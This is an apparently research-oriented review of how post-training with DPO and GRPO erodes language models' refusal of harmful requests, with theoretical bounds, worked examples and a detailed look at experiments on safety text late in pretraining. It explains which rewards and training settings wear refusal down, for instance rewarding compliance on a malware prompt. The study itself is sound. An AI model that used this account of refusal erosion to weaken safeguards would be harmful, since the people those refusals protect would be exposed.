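If g and s are statistically independent, the covariance is zero and safety does not change. The authors argue that a well-designed verifiable reward meets this condition because it is zero outside its task. For example, no answer to a malware request can pass an arithmetic check, so every path has g = 0 and w = 1, and the optimal policy is the reference policy.

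For cases where independence fails, they prove a second bound:

|drift| ≤ √χ²(π*‖π_ref), where χ² = E[(p*/p_ref − 1)²]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how unevenly training has rescaled the path probabilities. Because s lies between 0 and 1, the bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

The assumption of fixed success and safety rates is mild. It holds if each complete answer counts as its own path and if success and safety depend only on the prompt and the answer. Independence is a much stronger assumption, and whether it holds depends on the reward. Vojnovic and Yun give the same reweighting formula for reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a model of human preferences. If that model scores compliance above refusal on a harmful prompt, the covariance is negative and refusal falls. In this theory, refusal is safe under an arithmetic check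 because the check is unrelated to refusal, and GRPO with a helpfulness reward would not have this protection.

### A reward that favours compliance

Suppose the model refuses a harmful prompt with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. Refusing earns a reward of 0 and complying earns 1. These rewards could arise if a coding dataset contained a request for malware and the tests checked only whether the program worked. Let β be 0.5.

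Refusal has weight e⁰ = 1, and compliance has weight e² = 7.39. The mean weight is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7.39 = 1.639, so the probability of refusal under the optimal policy is 0.9 ÷ 1.639 = 0.549. The covariance formula gives the same result. If refusal counts as safe and compliance as unsafe, the covariance is 0.9 − 0.9 × 1.639 = −0.575. Dividing by 1.639 gives a drift of −0.351, or a loss of 35 percentage points. The chi-squared bound is 117 percentage points, which exceeds the 100-point maximum change in any rate.

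GRPO would probably lower refusal further than this, because its objective is slightly different. Vojnovic and Yun show that dividing rewards by their standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by it. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the penalty is at most half as strong as it would be with the full β, and it weakens as the model gives one kind of answer more consistently. GRPO's usual estimate of the KL penalty also behaves like the reverse KL divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), near a stable policy. The table shows results for the same prompt from Vojnovic and Yun's formula for large groups and from Cho and colleagues' formula. Refusal starts at 90% in every row.

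| β | Refusal by Cho and colleagues' formula | Refusal by Vojnovic and Yun's formula for GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 87% |
| 1 | 77% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 0.8% |

Mroueh analyses a third version, with standardised rewards and the ordinary KL penalty, in which refusal would drop to about 1% after a single fully optimised round with β at 0.5. The no-drift result still holds in both GRPO analyses, because an answer's weight depends only on its reward. If reward and safety are independent under the reference policy, reweighting by reward does not change the safety rate.

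These figures describe the end point of training, and a real run may stop far short of it. If the model complies only once in a thousand answers, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain a compliant answer to reinforce. Mroueh saw something similar when training a model with 0.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Average success rose from 21% to 37.5%, but it barely changed on sampled problems that the model never solved at the start. A very firm refusal should therefore be hard to erode with GRPO, even when the reward favours compliance.

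*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) gives a practical example of a task reward that conflicts with safety, although it concerns permission limits, not refusal. The base model completed tasks safely under restricted permissions in 72.9% of attempts. The rate fell to 25.0% after training on task reward alone. It was 91.7% when the reward also penalised violations, so the drop came from the missing penalty.

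### Harmful prompts outside the training set

The objective averages only over training prompts, and a typical mathematics run contains no requests for malware. In the proof, Cho and colleagues find the best policy for each training prompt separately. A malware request that is not in the data contributes nothing to the expected reward or the KL penalty. Two models that respond identically to every training problem therefore get the same score, even if one refuses 90% of malware requests and the other refuses 10%. In such a run, the theorems cover only the safety of answers to mathematics problems, which were unlikely to be harmful anyway.

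The theorems would cover malware requests if a developer added them to the training data with a reward of zero for every answer. All answers in a group would then have the same reward, and the KL penalty alone would pull the model back towards its original refusals. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used a similar method for the opposite purpose, applying an extra KL penalty to harmless prompts so that safety training would not cause over-refusal. The model refused 1.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest with the penalty and 6.6% without it.

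Arithmetic training can still change refusal because, as with DPO, an update on one prompt also affects others through the shared weights. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, work out the consequence for a model that chooses between two verdicts. Let ℓ be the log-odds of one verdict, the logarithm of its probability divided by that of the other. To first order, one GRPO step changes the log-odds on prompt j, whether or not j is in the batch, by:

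η Σᵢ Pᵢ ⟨∇ℓᵢ, ∇ℓⱼ⟩

Here η is the learning rate, and Pᵢ is the net push from the group of answers to prompt i. The inner product is positive when a weight change that raises the log-odds on prompt i also raises them on prompt j.

Their experiments suggest that this coupling can be strong. They trained two code models to judge whether programs were correct or buggy. The verdict "correct" earned a fixed reward, and "buggy" with a working counterexample earned a larger one. When the larger reward, multiplied by the model's initial success rate at finding counterexamples, was three times the fixed reward, the models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs. Only the verdict "correct" could earn a reward on correct programs, so the tendency to call them buggy came from updates on other programs. The study concerns bluffing, and its training data included both correct and buggy programs,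 so it shows that spillover can occur but not how much it affects refusal.

For refusal, let ℓⱼ be the log-odds of refusing a harmful prompt. Refusals hardly ever occur in arithmetic groups, so changes in ℓⱼ come from whatever separates correct answers from wrong ones, such as more careful working. Whether these changes raise or lower refusal depends on how the gradients align in a particular model. A small effect can add up if it is consistent. If each of 200 updates lowered the log-odds of refusal by 0.01, refusal would fall from 90% to 55%, the same fall as in the example where the reward favoured compliance. Lu and colleagues found that refusal eroded after training on greatest common divisors, which is evidence that the effect can be negative.

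### Very small KL penalties

The KL penalty might limit the side effect indirectly, since a model that changes little on the training prompts may also change little elsewhere. But the penalty's coefficient, β, is often very small in practice. Cho and colleagues report a β of 0.0001 for the 7B model and 0.001 for the 32B model. With β at 0.001, a path that always succeeds has e¹⁰⁰⁰ times the weight of one that always fails.

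At such values, the theory is close to its limit as β approaches zero. Suppose each path either always succeeds or always fails, and the model initially succeeds on a prompt with probability p. In the limit, failed paths disappear and successful ones become 1/p times as likely. The chi-squared divergence is then p × (1/p)² − 1 = 1/p − 1, and the bound becomes:

|drift| ≤ √(1/p − 1)

This bound allows a drift of 33 points when p is 0.9 and 100 points when p is 0.5. Since no rate can change by more than 100 points, the bound is uninformative at any initial success rate of 0.5 or less. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the starting models in the paper, solved 77.2% of problems on the MATH500 benchmark and 10.0% on the harder AIME24. For individual problems with those success rates, the bound would be 54 and 300 points.

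A simpler argument gives a tighter limit. Training can only remove the failed answers, which make up 1 − p of the total, so safety cannot change by more than 1 − p, or 23 percentage points for the easier problem and 90 for the harder one. Neither limit applies to harmful prompts missing from the training data.

The penalty coefficient varies widely across other recipes. Vojnovic and Yun cite a default of 0.04 in TRL, a widely used training library, and *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used 0.001 on GSM8K. *AgentMath* (2025) omits the penalty to encourage exploration, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also omits it. Without the penalty, the objective does not contain the reference policy, so the argument that the optimum stays close to that policy does not apply.

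Cho and colleagues found that harmfulness changed little in their RLVR models, but the KL penalty is unlikely to be the main reason because its coefficients were so small. They stopped training early, which limits how far the weights can move whatever the value of β. The updates that improved mathematical performance may also have had little effect on refusal in those models.

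## What the difference between offline and online training predicts

Only some of the differences between DPO and GRPO come from DPO being offline and GRPO being online. Two experiments from 2025 suggest that online training damages earlier skills less, but they compare it mainly with SFT, and neither reports refusal separately. A calculation shows that DPO and GRPO build their updates from the same kind of term, so the content of the training could matter as much as the algorithm.

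### Five differences

| Difference | DPO | GRPO | Inherent or chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the answers | Other models, or an earlier copy of the same model | The current model | Fixed or fresh answers: inherent. Author of DPO's pairs: chosen |
| How rejected answers lose probability | Each pair keeps pushing its rejected answer down, even if the model would never write it | The push ends once the model stops writing such answers | Inherent |
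| Where the reference policy applies | To the two answers in each pair | To sampled answers, through an optional KL penalty | DPO's term: inherent. GRPO's penalty: chosen |
| How far the weights move | Depends on learning rate, data and number of updates | Depends on the same settings, and on how often rewards differ within a group | Mostly chosen |
| What training rewards | Whatever the judge of the pairs preferred | Whatever the scoring rule grades highly | Chosen |

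Developers can narrow the first difference. DPO becomes nearly online if the model generates new response pairs every epoch, and GRPO becomes slightly offline if it reuses a batch for several updates. Using DPO for helpfulness and GRPO for arithmetic is also a convention, since a DPO dataset can pair correct arithmetic answers with incorrect ones.

### Evidence that online training forgets less

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. GRPO's reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping older skills. GRPO improved performance on the new task while scores on six benchmarks of older skills barely moved. SFT reached similar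 accuracy on the new task only with substantial losses on those benchmarks, which were steepest in mathematics. The six benchmarks cover knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and coding, but not refusal of harmful requests.

They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under any training method. The best predictor was KL(π₀‖π), the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, averaged over prompts from the new task. In a toy experiment with a small image classifier, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change explained 34–58%. In the language models, it explained 71%. In the toy experiment, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when its labels were the correct ones closest to the model's existing behaviour. On this account, offline training causes more forgetting only because it usually moves the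 model further from the original.

The closest thing to a DPO comparison is a test of four methods on the chemistry questions. The two online methods were GRPO and a variant that trained only on the model's own correct answers. The two offline methods were SFT and SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference policy. Models trained online kept more of their older skills than models trained with SFT or SimPO, which had similar results. All four methods trained the model toward correct answers, so the content of the reward was roughly constant, and the test is fairly direct evidence that offline data has an effect. But both answers in each SimPO pair came from outside the model, and a model trained with DPO on its own answers might drift less.

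A small example shows why online training might drift less. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its usual style with probability 0.5, correctly in an unusual style with probability 0.1, and wrongly with probability 0.4. If training only removes the wrong answers, the two correct styles rise to 0.83 and 0.17, and KL(π‖π₀) is log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. If the SFT examples all use the unusual style, KL(π‖π₀) can reach log(1/0.1), or 2.30 nats, with the same accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct policy closest to the original model if the available policies form a convex set, a condition that language models do not generally meet.

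*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The SFT answers came from a larger Llama model. The table shows the average drop, in percentage points, on tasks outside the training data for the two largest of the four models. Negative numbers are gains.

| Model | Training task | Loss after SFT | Loss after GRPO |
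|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 27.8 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 38.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic | 36.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction following | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 14.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. Models trained with a simpler policy-gradient method also forgot little. The paper therefore attributes the limited forgetting to training the model on its own current answers.

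The study has no DPO runs, but its SFT variants suggest how DPO might behave. SFT on correct answers the model wrote before training still caused heavy forgetting, while SFT on answers it rewrote every epoch caused little or none. If the same holds for preference training, DPO on the model's own earlier answers would not prevent forgetting, but DPO on regularly refreshed pairs might. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise reports more forgetting from SFT on a self-teacher's successful answers than from its online method.

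Two of the five tests outside the training task in *Retaining by Doing* measure safety, but the paper reports only the average change across all five. A 10-point loss on one safety test would lower that average by 2 points, and a gain on another test could offset it. The near-zero average changes for GRPO are therefore weak evidence that refusal survived.

A theoretical argument for online training is based on the difference between forward and reverse KL divergence. Forward KL averages over answers from the target distribution, as SFT does, while reverse KL averages over answers from the policy, as reinforcement learning does (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models a policy as a mixture of an old behaviour, with weight w, and a new one. If the two behaviours never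 produce the same answer, the SFT loss on new data is log[1/(1 − w)] plus a constant, which is lowest when w is zero, so SFT eliminates the old behaviour. Training with reverse KL keeps it if the target distribution includes it.

That condition is a weak point when the old behaviour is refusal, because a reward for correct sums sets no target for malware requests. In this theory, even some online methods can lose the old behaviour if the new one earns more reward and the KL penalty is too weak. The theorems do not cover DPO, which learns from contrasts between answers rather than simply imitating new data.

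### The limits of KL drift as an explanation

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained vision-language models on five recent reasoning tasks in sequence. Reinforcement learning still caused substantial forgetting. They suggest that earlier studies understated the problem by using older benchmarks, which may have been in the models' pretraining data. GRPO's KL penalty did not help in their experiments, and it slowed learning of the new tasks.

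Their theory bounds forgetting by the drift on prompts from the old task. If refusing earns 1 and complying earns 0, the bound becomes:

|refusal erosion| ≤ √(D/2)

D is the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one over whole answers to harmful prompts. If D is 0.02 nats, the refusal rate on those prompts cannot change by more than 10 percentage points. For a model trained on arithmetic, Shenfeld and colleagues' measure would use drift on arithmetic prompts, which does not limit the change in refusal. That drift predicts forgetting only if it tracks drift on harmful prompts, and Luo and colleagues argue that this requires the old and new tasks to be close.

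Other results also weaken the link between KL drift and forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two. Llama-3.2-1B moved by a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on arithmetic, with no average loss on other tasks, while Qwen-2.5-1.5B moved by only 3.0 after SFT on its own answers to knowledge questions and lost 14.0 points. In a small experiment with a different measure of distance, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than a deliberately harsh SFT run, although the two runs drifted nearly equally far.

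Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, question whether online data help at all. They used distillation, in which a small student model learns to match a larger teacher's probabilities for each token, so they could change which model wrote the answers while keeping the rest of the training fixed. At the lower of two learning rates, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points, whether the student (online) or the teacher (offline) wrote the answers. At a rate five times higher, the scores fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. In a finer sweep of learning rates on an arithmetic task, offline training caused slightly less forgetting than online training in nearly every matched comparison.

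This distillation result shows that a difference in learning rate can have a much larger effect than the source of the answers. We could therefore learn little about either DPO or GRPO from a comparison in which they use different rates. The result does not show that the two would cause equal forgetting, because distillation has no rewards or rejected answers.

### One formula for both algorithms

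Let y_r be a refusal of a harmful prompt h. Suppose a training step changes the weights by ηU, where η is the learning rate and U is the direction of the update. To first order, the log probability of the refusal changes by:

Δ log π(y_r|h) ≈ η ⟨∇log π(y_r|h), U⟩

The GRPO formula from Bottman and Oblomkov is a special case, and they credit the first-order account to Ren and Sutherland (2025). For plain gradient steps, DPO and GRPO share one form of update:

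U = Σ c_k ∇log π(y_k|x_k)

The sum runs over the training answers y_k and their prompts x_k. In DPO, the coefficient c_k is +βσ(−βΔ) for a preferred answer and −βσ(−βΔ) for a rejected one. In GRPO, if we ignore clipping and the KL penalty, it is the answer's advantage divided by both the group size and the answer's length. So the algorithms differ in which answers enter the sum and how much weight each one gets.

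Even those differences nearly disappear when the SFT model has just written two equally long answers to an arithmetic problem, one right and one wrong. GRPO with a group of two gives the answers advantages of +1 and −1, while DPO with β at 0.1 gives them initial coefficients of +0.05 and −0.05. The two updates point in the same direction, so with suitably scaled learning rates they have the same first-order effect on refusal. Later updates differ because GRPO samples new answers while DPO reuses the same pair.

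Subtraction also removes whatever the two answers have in common. If the right answer's gradient has an inner product of −30 with the refusal's gradient and the wrong answer's has −20, subtracting leaves −10. SFT subtracts nothing, so it may have larger side effects than DPO or GRPO, and comparing SFT with GRPO could overstate the gap between DPO and GRPO. The SimPO result is evidence against this, because SimPO also subtracts and still behaved like SFT. But its preferred and rejected answers came from different sources, so they may have had less in common to cancel.

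The source of the answers can also affect the size of the update. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.9, a small increase in that token's score raises its log probability by 0.1 times as much. For a token with a probability of 0.01, the factor is 0.99. Answers from another model tend to contain more unlikely tokens, so they should produce larger gradients. This gives GRPO an advantage over DPO trained on another model's answers, but a much smaller one over DPO trained on answers the model has just written.

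Wang and colleagues use a first-order argument to predict which SFT examples will harm safety. An example moves the weights towards a harmful copy of the model if that copy gives the example's answer a higher probability than the original model does. Whether training moves the weights towards or away from the harmful copy therefore depends on what the answer contains.

A first-order formula is reliable only for small steps. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, the weights at first drifted quickly towards the harmful copy, while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score later dropped below 1, even though the drift had slowed. If refusal behaves similarly, two algorithms that look equally safe after a short run could differ greatly after a longer one.

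### A geometric account of sudden loss

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a theory of why damage might start slowly and then accelerate. They measure damage as the fall in the average log probability of safe answers, and they assume that the starting model already matches the distribution of safe answers exactly. The first-order change in the average is then zero, and for a small weight change Δθ the damage is about:

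½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly each change in the weights alters the model's answers to safety prompts. The assumption of an exact match means that any change in those answers counts as damage. The theory in this form therefore cannot describe training that increases refusal, although the authors say that their results extend to weaker conditions. The fourth-power law has three conditions:

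- Low-rank sensitivity: only a few directions in the space of weights strongly affect safety.
- Initial orthogonality: the first training gradient is almost perpendicular to those directions.
- Curvature coupling: as the weights move, the gradient turns towards those directions, with a strength of at least γ.

Movement in the sensitive directions, weighted by its effect on safety, then grows at least as fast as γt²/2, where t is training time. Damage grows with the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as γ²t⁴/8. At that rate, doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16. If the gradient pointed partly into the sensitive directions from the start, damage would grow with t², and doubling the time would multiply it by 4.

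The lower bound on damage also subtracts a remainder that can grow as fast as t³. Early in training, t³ is larger than t⁴, so the law doesn't follow unless the remainder is negligible for some other reason.

The experiments support only part of the theory. Springer and colleagues found that a few directions dominate F. They also fine-tuned two small models with SFT and measured how much the weight changes overlapped with the sensitive directions. In full fine-tuning, greater overlap mostly went with more harmful answers, but the relationship was unclear in LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They did not measure γ because it required too much computation, and the main experiments do not test whether damage follows t⁴.

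The results also do not show that damage is inevitable. On a five-point harmfulness scale, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. Full fine-tuning on the same problems raised its score to 1.38, and raised Qwen3-1.7B's from 1.24 to 3.42. Shenfeld and colleagues' toy experiment raises another doubt, because a weight-change measure based on F explained only 58% of the variation in forgetting, while KL drift on the new task explained 96%.

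The proof assumes that the weights follow the gradient of a smooth loss continuously. DPO on a fixed dataset has such a loss, so the proof covers an idealised DPO run that meets the three conditions. GRPO is less straightforward, because its data change with the policy. With 0-or-1 rewards, very large groups and no clipping, KL penalty or length weighting, its average update on a prompt is:

∇p / √[p(1 − p)]

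The update in this idealised version of GRPO is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, where p is the probability of a correct answer, so the proof can also cover it as long as p stays strictly between 0 and 1. The proof does not cover ordinary GRPO with clipping. Real DPO and GRPO runs also use random batches and optimisers such as AdamW, so they do not follow the gradient exactly.

Even where the proof applies, it does not establish which algorithm erodes refusal more. If the DPO and GRPO runs start from the same SFT checkpoint, they have the same sensitive directions, but γ and the initial overlap depend on the training data and the loss.

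### Three hypotheses

The loss of refusal could come from offline data, from what the reward or preferences favour, or from any sustained update that omits safety. These explanations can overlap, but they predict different results in an experiment that gives DPO and GRPO comparable amounts of training from the same SFT checkpoint.

It is better to match the DPO and GRPO runs on improvement on a shared task than on number of updates, because many GRPO groups may provide no signal. The main comparison should not match the runs on KL drift, because greater drift is the proposed mechanism by which offline data cause harm. A second comparison at equal drift could then test whether drift explains any gap.

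Each algorithm also needs to be used to train on both arithmetic and helpfulness data, because comparing DPO on helpfulness pairs with GRPO on arithmetic cannot separate the first two hypotheses. Both predict more erosion under DPO in that comparison. The content hypothesis fits the covariance theorem, in which a reward unrelated to safety leaves refusal unchanged on the training prompts. The third hypothesis is the broadest, so a long training run that omits safety data and leaves refusal intact would be strong evidence against it.

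| Hypothesis | DPO and GRPO on the same content | Arithmetic and helpfulness under the same algorithm | What should reduce erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline data are the cause | DPO loses more refusal on either content | Similar losses | Refreshing DPO's pairs with the current model's answers |
| The content of the reward or preferences is the cause | Similar losses | Helpfulness loses more, especially if it favours answering over declining | Removing rewards or preferences that favour compliance |
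| Any sustained update that omits safety is enough | Both lose refusal, and longer runs lose more | Both lose refusal, perhaps at different speeds | Stopping earlier or adding training that rewards refusal |

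## DPO and GRPO run from matched checkpoints

Lu and colleagues (July 2026) ran DPO and GRPO from the same SFT checkpoints, in the closest existing test of the three hypotheses. Both algorithms lowered refusal, but less so in a model trained on safety-related text at the very end of pretraining. Erosion therefore requires neither offline data nor a preference for helpful answers. The experiment cannot show which algorithm erodes refusal more, because the DPO and GRPO runs differed in task, data and amount of training.

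### Six copies of one model

Lu and colleagues mainly studied pretraining. They wanted to know whether models that behave alike after SFT can still react differently to the next stage. They made six copies of an early OLMo-2-1B checkpoint, taken after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining, and trained each copy on another 500 million tokens of a different kind of text. They call this additional training the final window.

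| Branch | Text in the final window | Unique tokens available |
|---|---|---|
| Web | FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text | 16.7 billion |
| DCLM | Web text selected with a different filter | 635 million |
| Normative | Prose about how AI models should behave and what people value | 396 million |
| Safety | Harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of them | 219 million |
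| Mathematics | Mathematical web text | 440 million |
| Synthetic education | Machine-written educational text | 1.05 billion |

They repeated the smaller collections to reach 500 million tokens, so the safety branch read its text about 2.3 times.

Every branch then had the same SFT on 100,000 instruction examples and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. DPO took 469 steps, with β at 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The web and safety branches also had GRPO, starting from their SFT checkpoints rather than the DPO models. This avoids the problem with most released models, where reinforcement learning follows DPO.

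The main results are averages over three random seeds. The seeds varied SFT, the later training and the evaluation, but not the final window of pretraining, so the spread across seeds excludes any random variation from that window.

### Where the refusal came from

The comparison makes sense only if SFT taught the models to refuse and the later stage removed some of that refusal. Every branch had the same refusal examples in its SFT data. Lu and colleagues also ran SFT directly on the 49-billion-token checkpoint, with no final window. That model refused 87.6% of harmful prompts, compared with 89.5% for the web branch and 88.2% for the safety branch. The safety text therefore neither produced the refusal nor noticeably raised it.

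Other work on models before SFT supports this. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) found that the released OLMo-2-1B base model rarely refused 60 AdvBench prompts, while the SFT checkpoint and every later one refused nearly all of them. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared the internal direction that controls refusal in a finished model with its closest precursor in the base model. Their cosine similarity was 0.155, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.999 for the directions that encode moral content. The paper concludes that post-training builds most of the refusal mechanism from scratch.

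### Erosion under DPO and GRPO

The GRPO runs used two arithmetic tasks. In one, the model had to find the greatest common divisor of two integers between 1 and 1,000. In the other, Countdown, it had to reach a target number by combining three or four given numbers with the four basic operations. Each task had 4,000 training problems and 400 held-out ones. Both runs included a KL penalty.

The table shows erosion in percentage points, averaged over AdvBench, BeaverTails and XSTest-unsafe. The share avoided is protection divided by the web branch's erosion.

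| Training after SFT | Web branch erosion | Safety branch erosion | Protection (± standard deviation) | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 ± 0.9 | 25% |
| GRPO on common divisors | 16.9 | 6.1 | 10.8 ± 1.0 | 64% |
| GRPO on Countdown | 18.2 | 10.5 | 7.7 ± 3.4 | 42% |

The two branches learned the arithmetic about equally well, so a failure to learn the new task does not explain why the safety branch kept its refusal. On common divisors, accuracy rose from near zero to 59.4% in the web branch and 58.7% in the safety branch. On Countdown, the branches reached 40.0% and 39.8%, respectively.

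The web branch lost 17 to 18 points under GRPO, even though the arithmetic reward had nothing to do with refusal. The KL penalty did not prevent the loss, presumably because it covered only the training prompts.

Three seeds give wide margins of error. The t-based 95% interval for protection is about 6.0 to 10.4 points under DPO and 8.3 to 13.3 under GRPO on common divisors. For Countdown it is −0.7 to 16.1, so that result alone would not establish protection. The web branch's erosion is clearer, with intervals of roughly 10 to 24 points on common divisors and 14 to 22 on Countdown.

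Under DPO, protection varied a great deal between test sets:

| Test set | Web branch erosion | Safety branch erosion | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest-unsafe | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |

XSTest-unsafe, the smallest set, accounts for about two-thirds of the average protection. The effect has the same direction on all three sets, but the 8.2-point average would be much smaller with a different mix of prompts. For Countdown, protection was also largest on XSTest-unsafe.

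### What in the final window mattered

Several controls, all run with DPO, narrow down what protected the safety branch. Extra training of any kind gave some protection. The model with no final window lost 37.8 points of refusal, 5.6 more than the web branch. On AdvBench, an extra 500 million tokens of ordinary web text reduced erosion from 21.6 to 11.7 points. This reduction was three times as large as the further reduction from using safety text instead. Comparing the web and safety branches excludes this general benefit and measures only the effect of the content.

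Most other content did not help. The DCLM and mathematics branches were no better protected than the web branch. The normative branch was slightly better than the web branch on two test sets and worse on the third. The normative text contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text, so exposure to sentences such as "I cannot help with that" probably does not by itself explain why the safety branch kept refusing. Lu and colleagues suggest that critiques of harmful answers matter more, although they had no branch with the scenarios but without the critiques.

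The synthetic education branch is harder to explain. It had strong protection on XSTest-unsafe, some on BeaverTails and little on AdvBench. Its overall refusal rate after DPO did not differ significantly from the safety branch's (p = 0.59), while each of the other four branches refused significantly less. Safety text was the most consistent source of protection, but educational text with no safety purpose may also have provided a good deal.

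Repeating the safety text did not cause the protection, which averaged 8.3 points when the model read the text only once, compared with 9.1 points for the repeated version in the same rerun.

The order of the training text had a large effect on how much refusal DPO removed. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same DCLM web text and safety text in opposite orders. DPO removed an average of 20.9 points of refusal across the three test sets when the safety text came last, and 35.9 points when it came first. Training on web text after the safety text had apparently undone the benefit.

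Safety data may also help when it is introduced before the end of pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) kept the data sources fixed and varied when the safety interventions began. Interventions that began after 20% to 60% of pretraining were often the most robust to later harmless fine-tuning. The two findings are compatible if those interventions continued to the end, because the final stretch of pretraining would then still have included safety data.

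### Other preference data, another model and another detector

Lu and colleagues repeated the DPO comparison with preferences from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. This dataset was smaller, with about 20,000 usable comparisons, and training ran for 160 steps. They also repeated the whole procedure with UltraFeedback on Pythia-1B, a model from a different family, at a similar point in its pretraining.

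| DPO run | Web branch erosion | Safety branch erosion | Protection | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, UltraFeedback | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 | 25% |
| OLMo 2, Chatbot Arena | 9.1 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 25% |
| Pythia, UltraFeedback | 25.3 | 10.5 | 14.8 | 58% |

The safety branch avoided the same share of the refusal loss with both preference sets, even though UltraFeedback removed more than three times as much refusal as the other set. The Pythia branches were less well matched after SFT, when the safety branch refused 79.6% of harmful prompts and the web branch 84.3%. The safety branch still ended about 10 points higher, refusing 69.1% against the web branch's 59.0%.

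The evidence from a lower learning rate is less clear. In the main text, Lu and colleagues report that reducing the rate to 2 × 10⁻⁷ lowered erosion in both branches but preserved the gap between them. In the appendix, they describe the refusal rates after this DPO run as close. The web branch started 1.3 points ahead, so if they finished level, protection would have been only about 1.3 points.

Scoring with WildGuard confirmed the DPO result. Average protection over five test sets was 8.2 points with WildGuard and 9.3 with keyword scoring. Without OR-Bench-Hard, which tests over-refusal, the averages were 7.1 and 8.3.

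This check covered the SFT and DPO models but not the GRPO models, so the GRPO figures rely on keyword detection alone. This is a more serious weakness for GRPO than it would be for DPO, because a small model trained intensively on arithmetic might respond to a malware request with a number or a broken calculation. The keyword detector would count that as a loss of refusal, although the model had not complied. WildGuard scores or a sample of the answers would show how often this happened.

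### Equal refusal rates may hide a difference in firmness

The argument depends on the branches being alike before DPO or GRPO. Lu and colleagues compared the branches' refusal rates after SFT with Welch's t-test and found no significant difference between the safety branch and any other, though p was 0.069 for the web branch. With three seeds per branch, a real difference can easily miss the usual threshold of 0.05, so this doesn't prove the branches were equivalent. If the test used the averages quoted above, the 95% interval for the gap between the web and safety branches runs from almost 3 points in the web branch's favour to a fraction of a point in the safety branch's favour.

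Another test in the paper does find a difference somewhere among the six branches after SFT. An analysis of variance on refusal gave F = 3.3, which corresponds to p ≈ 0.04 with six branches and three seeds each. After DPO, F rose to 16.4, so the branches were much further apart by then.

The web branch started with a slightly higher refusal rate than the safety branch, but after DPO it refused fewer harmful prompts, about 57% compared with about 64%. The small initial gap therefore cannot explain the main result. The more important question is whether equal refusal rates meant equally firm refusals.

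The evaluation used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most likely next token. A prompt that the model would refuse 55% of the time when sampling therefore counts the same as one it would refuse 99% of the time. Suppose a single opening token decides whether the model refuses, and on some prompt the web branch refuses with probability 0.73 (log-odds of 1) and the safety branch with probability 0.95 (log-odds of 3). Both refuse under greedy decoding. If DPO then lowers the log-odds by 2 in each branch, the probabilities fall to 0.27 and 0.73. The same change in log-odds makes the web branch comply, while the safety branch still refuses.

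In that case, the safety text would have made refusal firmer from the start, and the safety branch would be no less sensitive to training. The practical lesson would be much the same, because a standard test after SFT would still not reveal the difference. But a developer could find it before DPO by measuring the probability of refusal on each prompt. The paper doesn't report these probabilities.

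Capability scores were also only a loose check on how similar the branches were. The branches scored about 25% on MMLU, which is what guessing would produce on a multiple-choice knowledge test with four options. Easier benchmarks were more informative. Across four of these tasks, the safety branch averaged slightly less than the web branch after DPO (40.2% compared with 41.1%), and the gap was already present after SFT.

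### Equal movement and no identified mechanism

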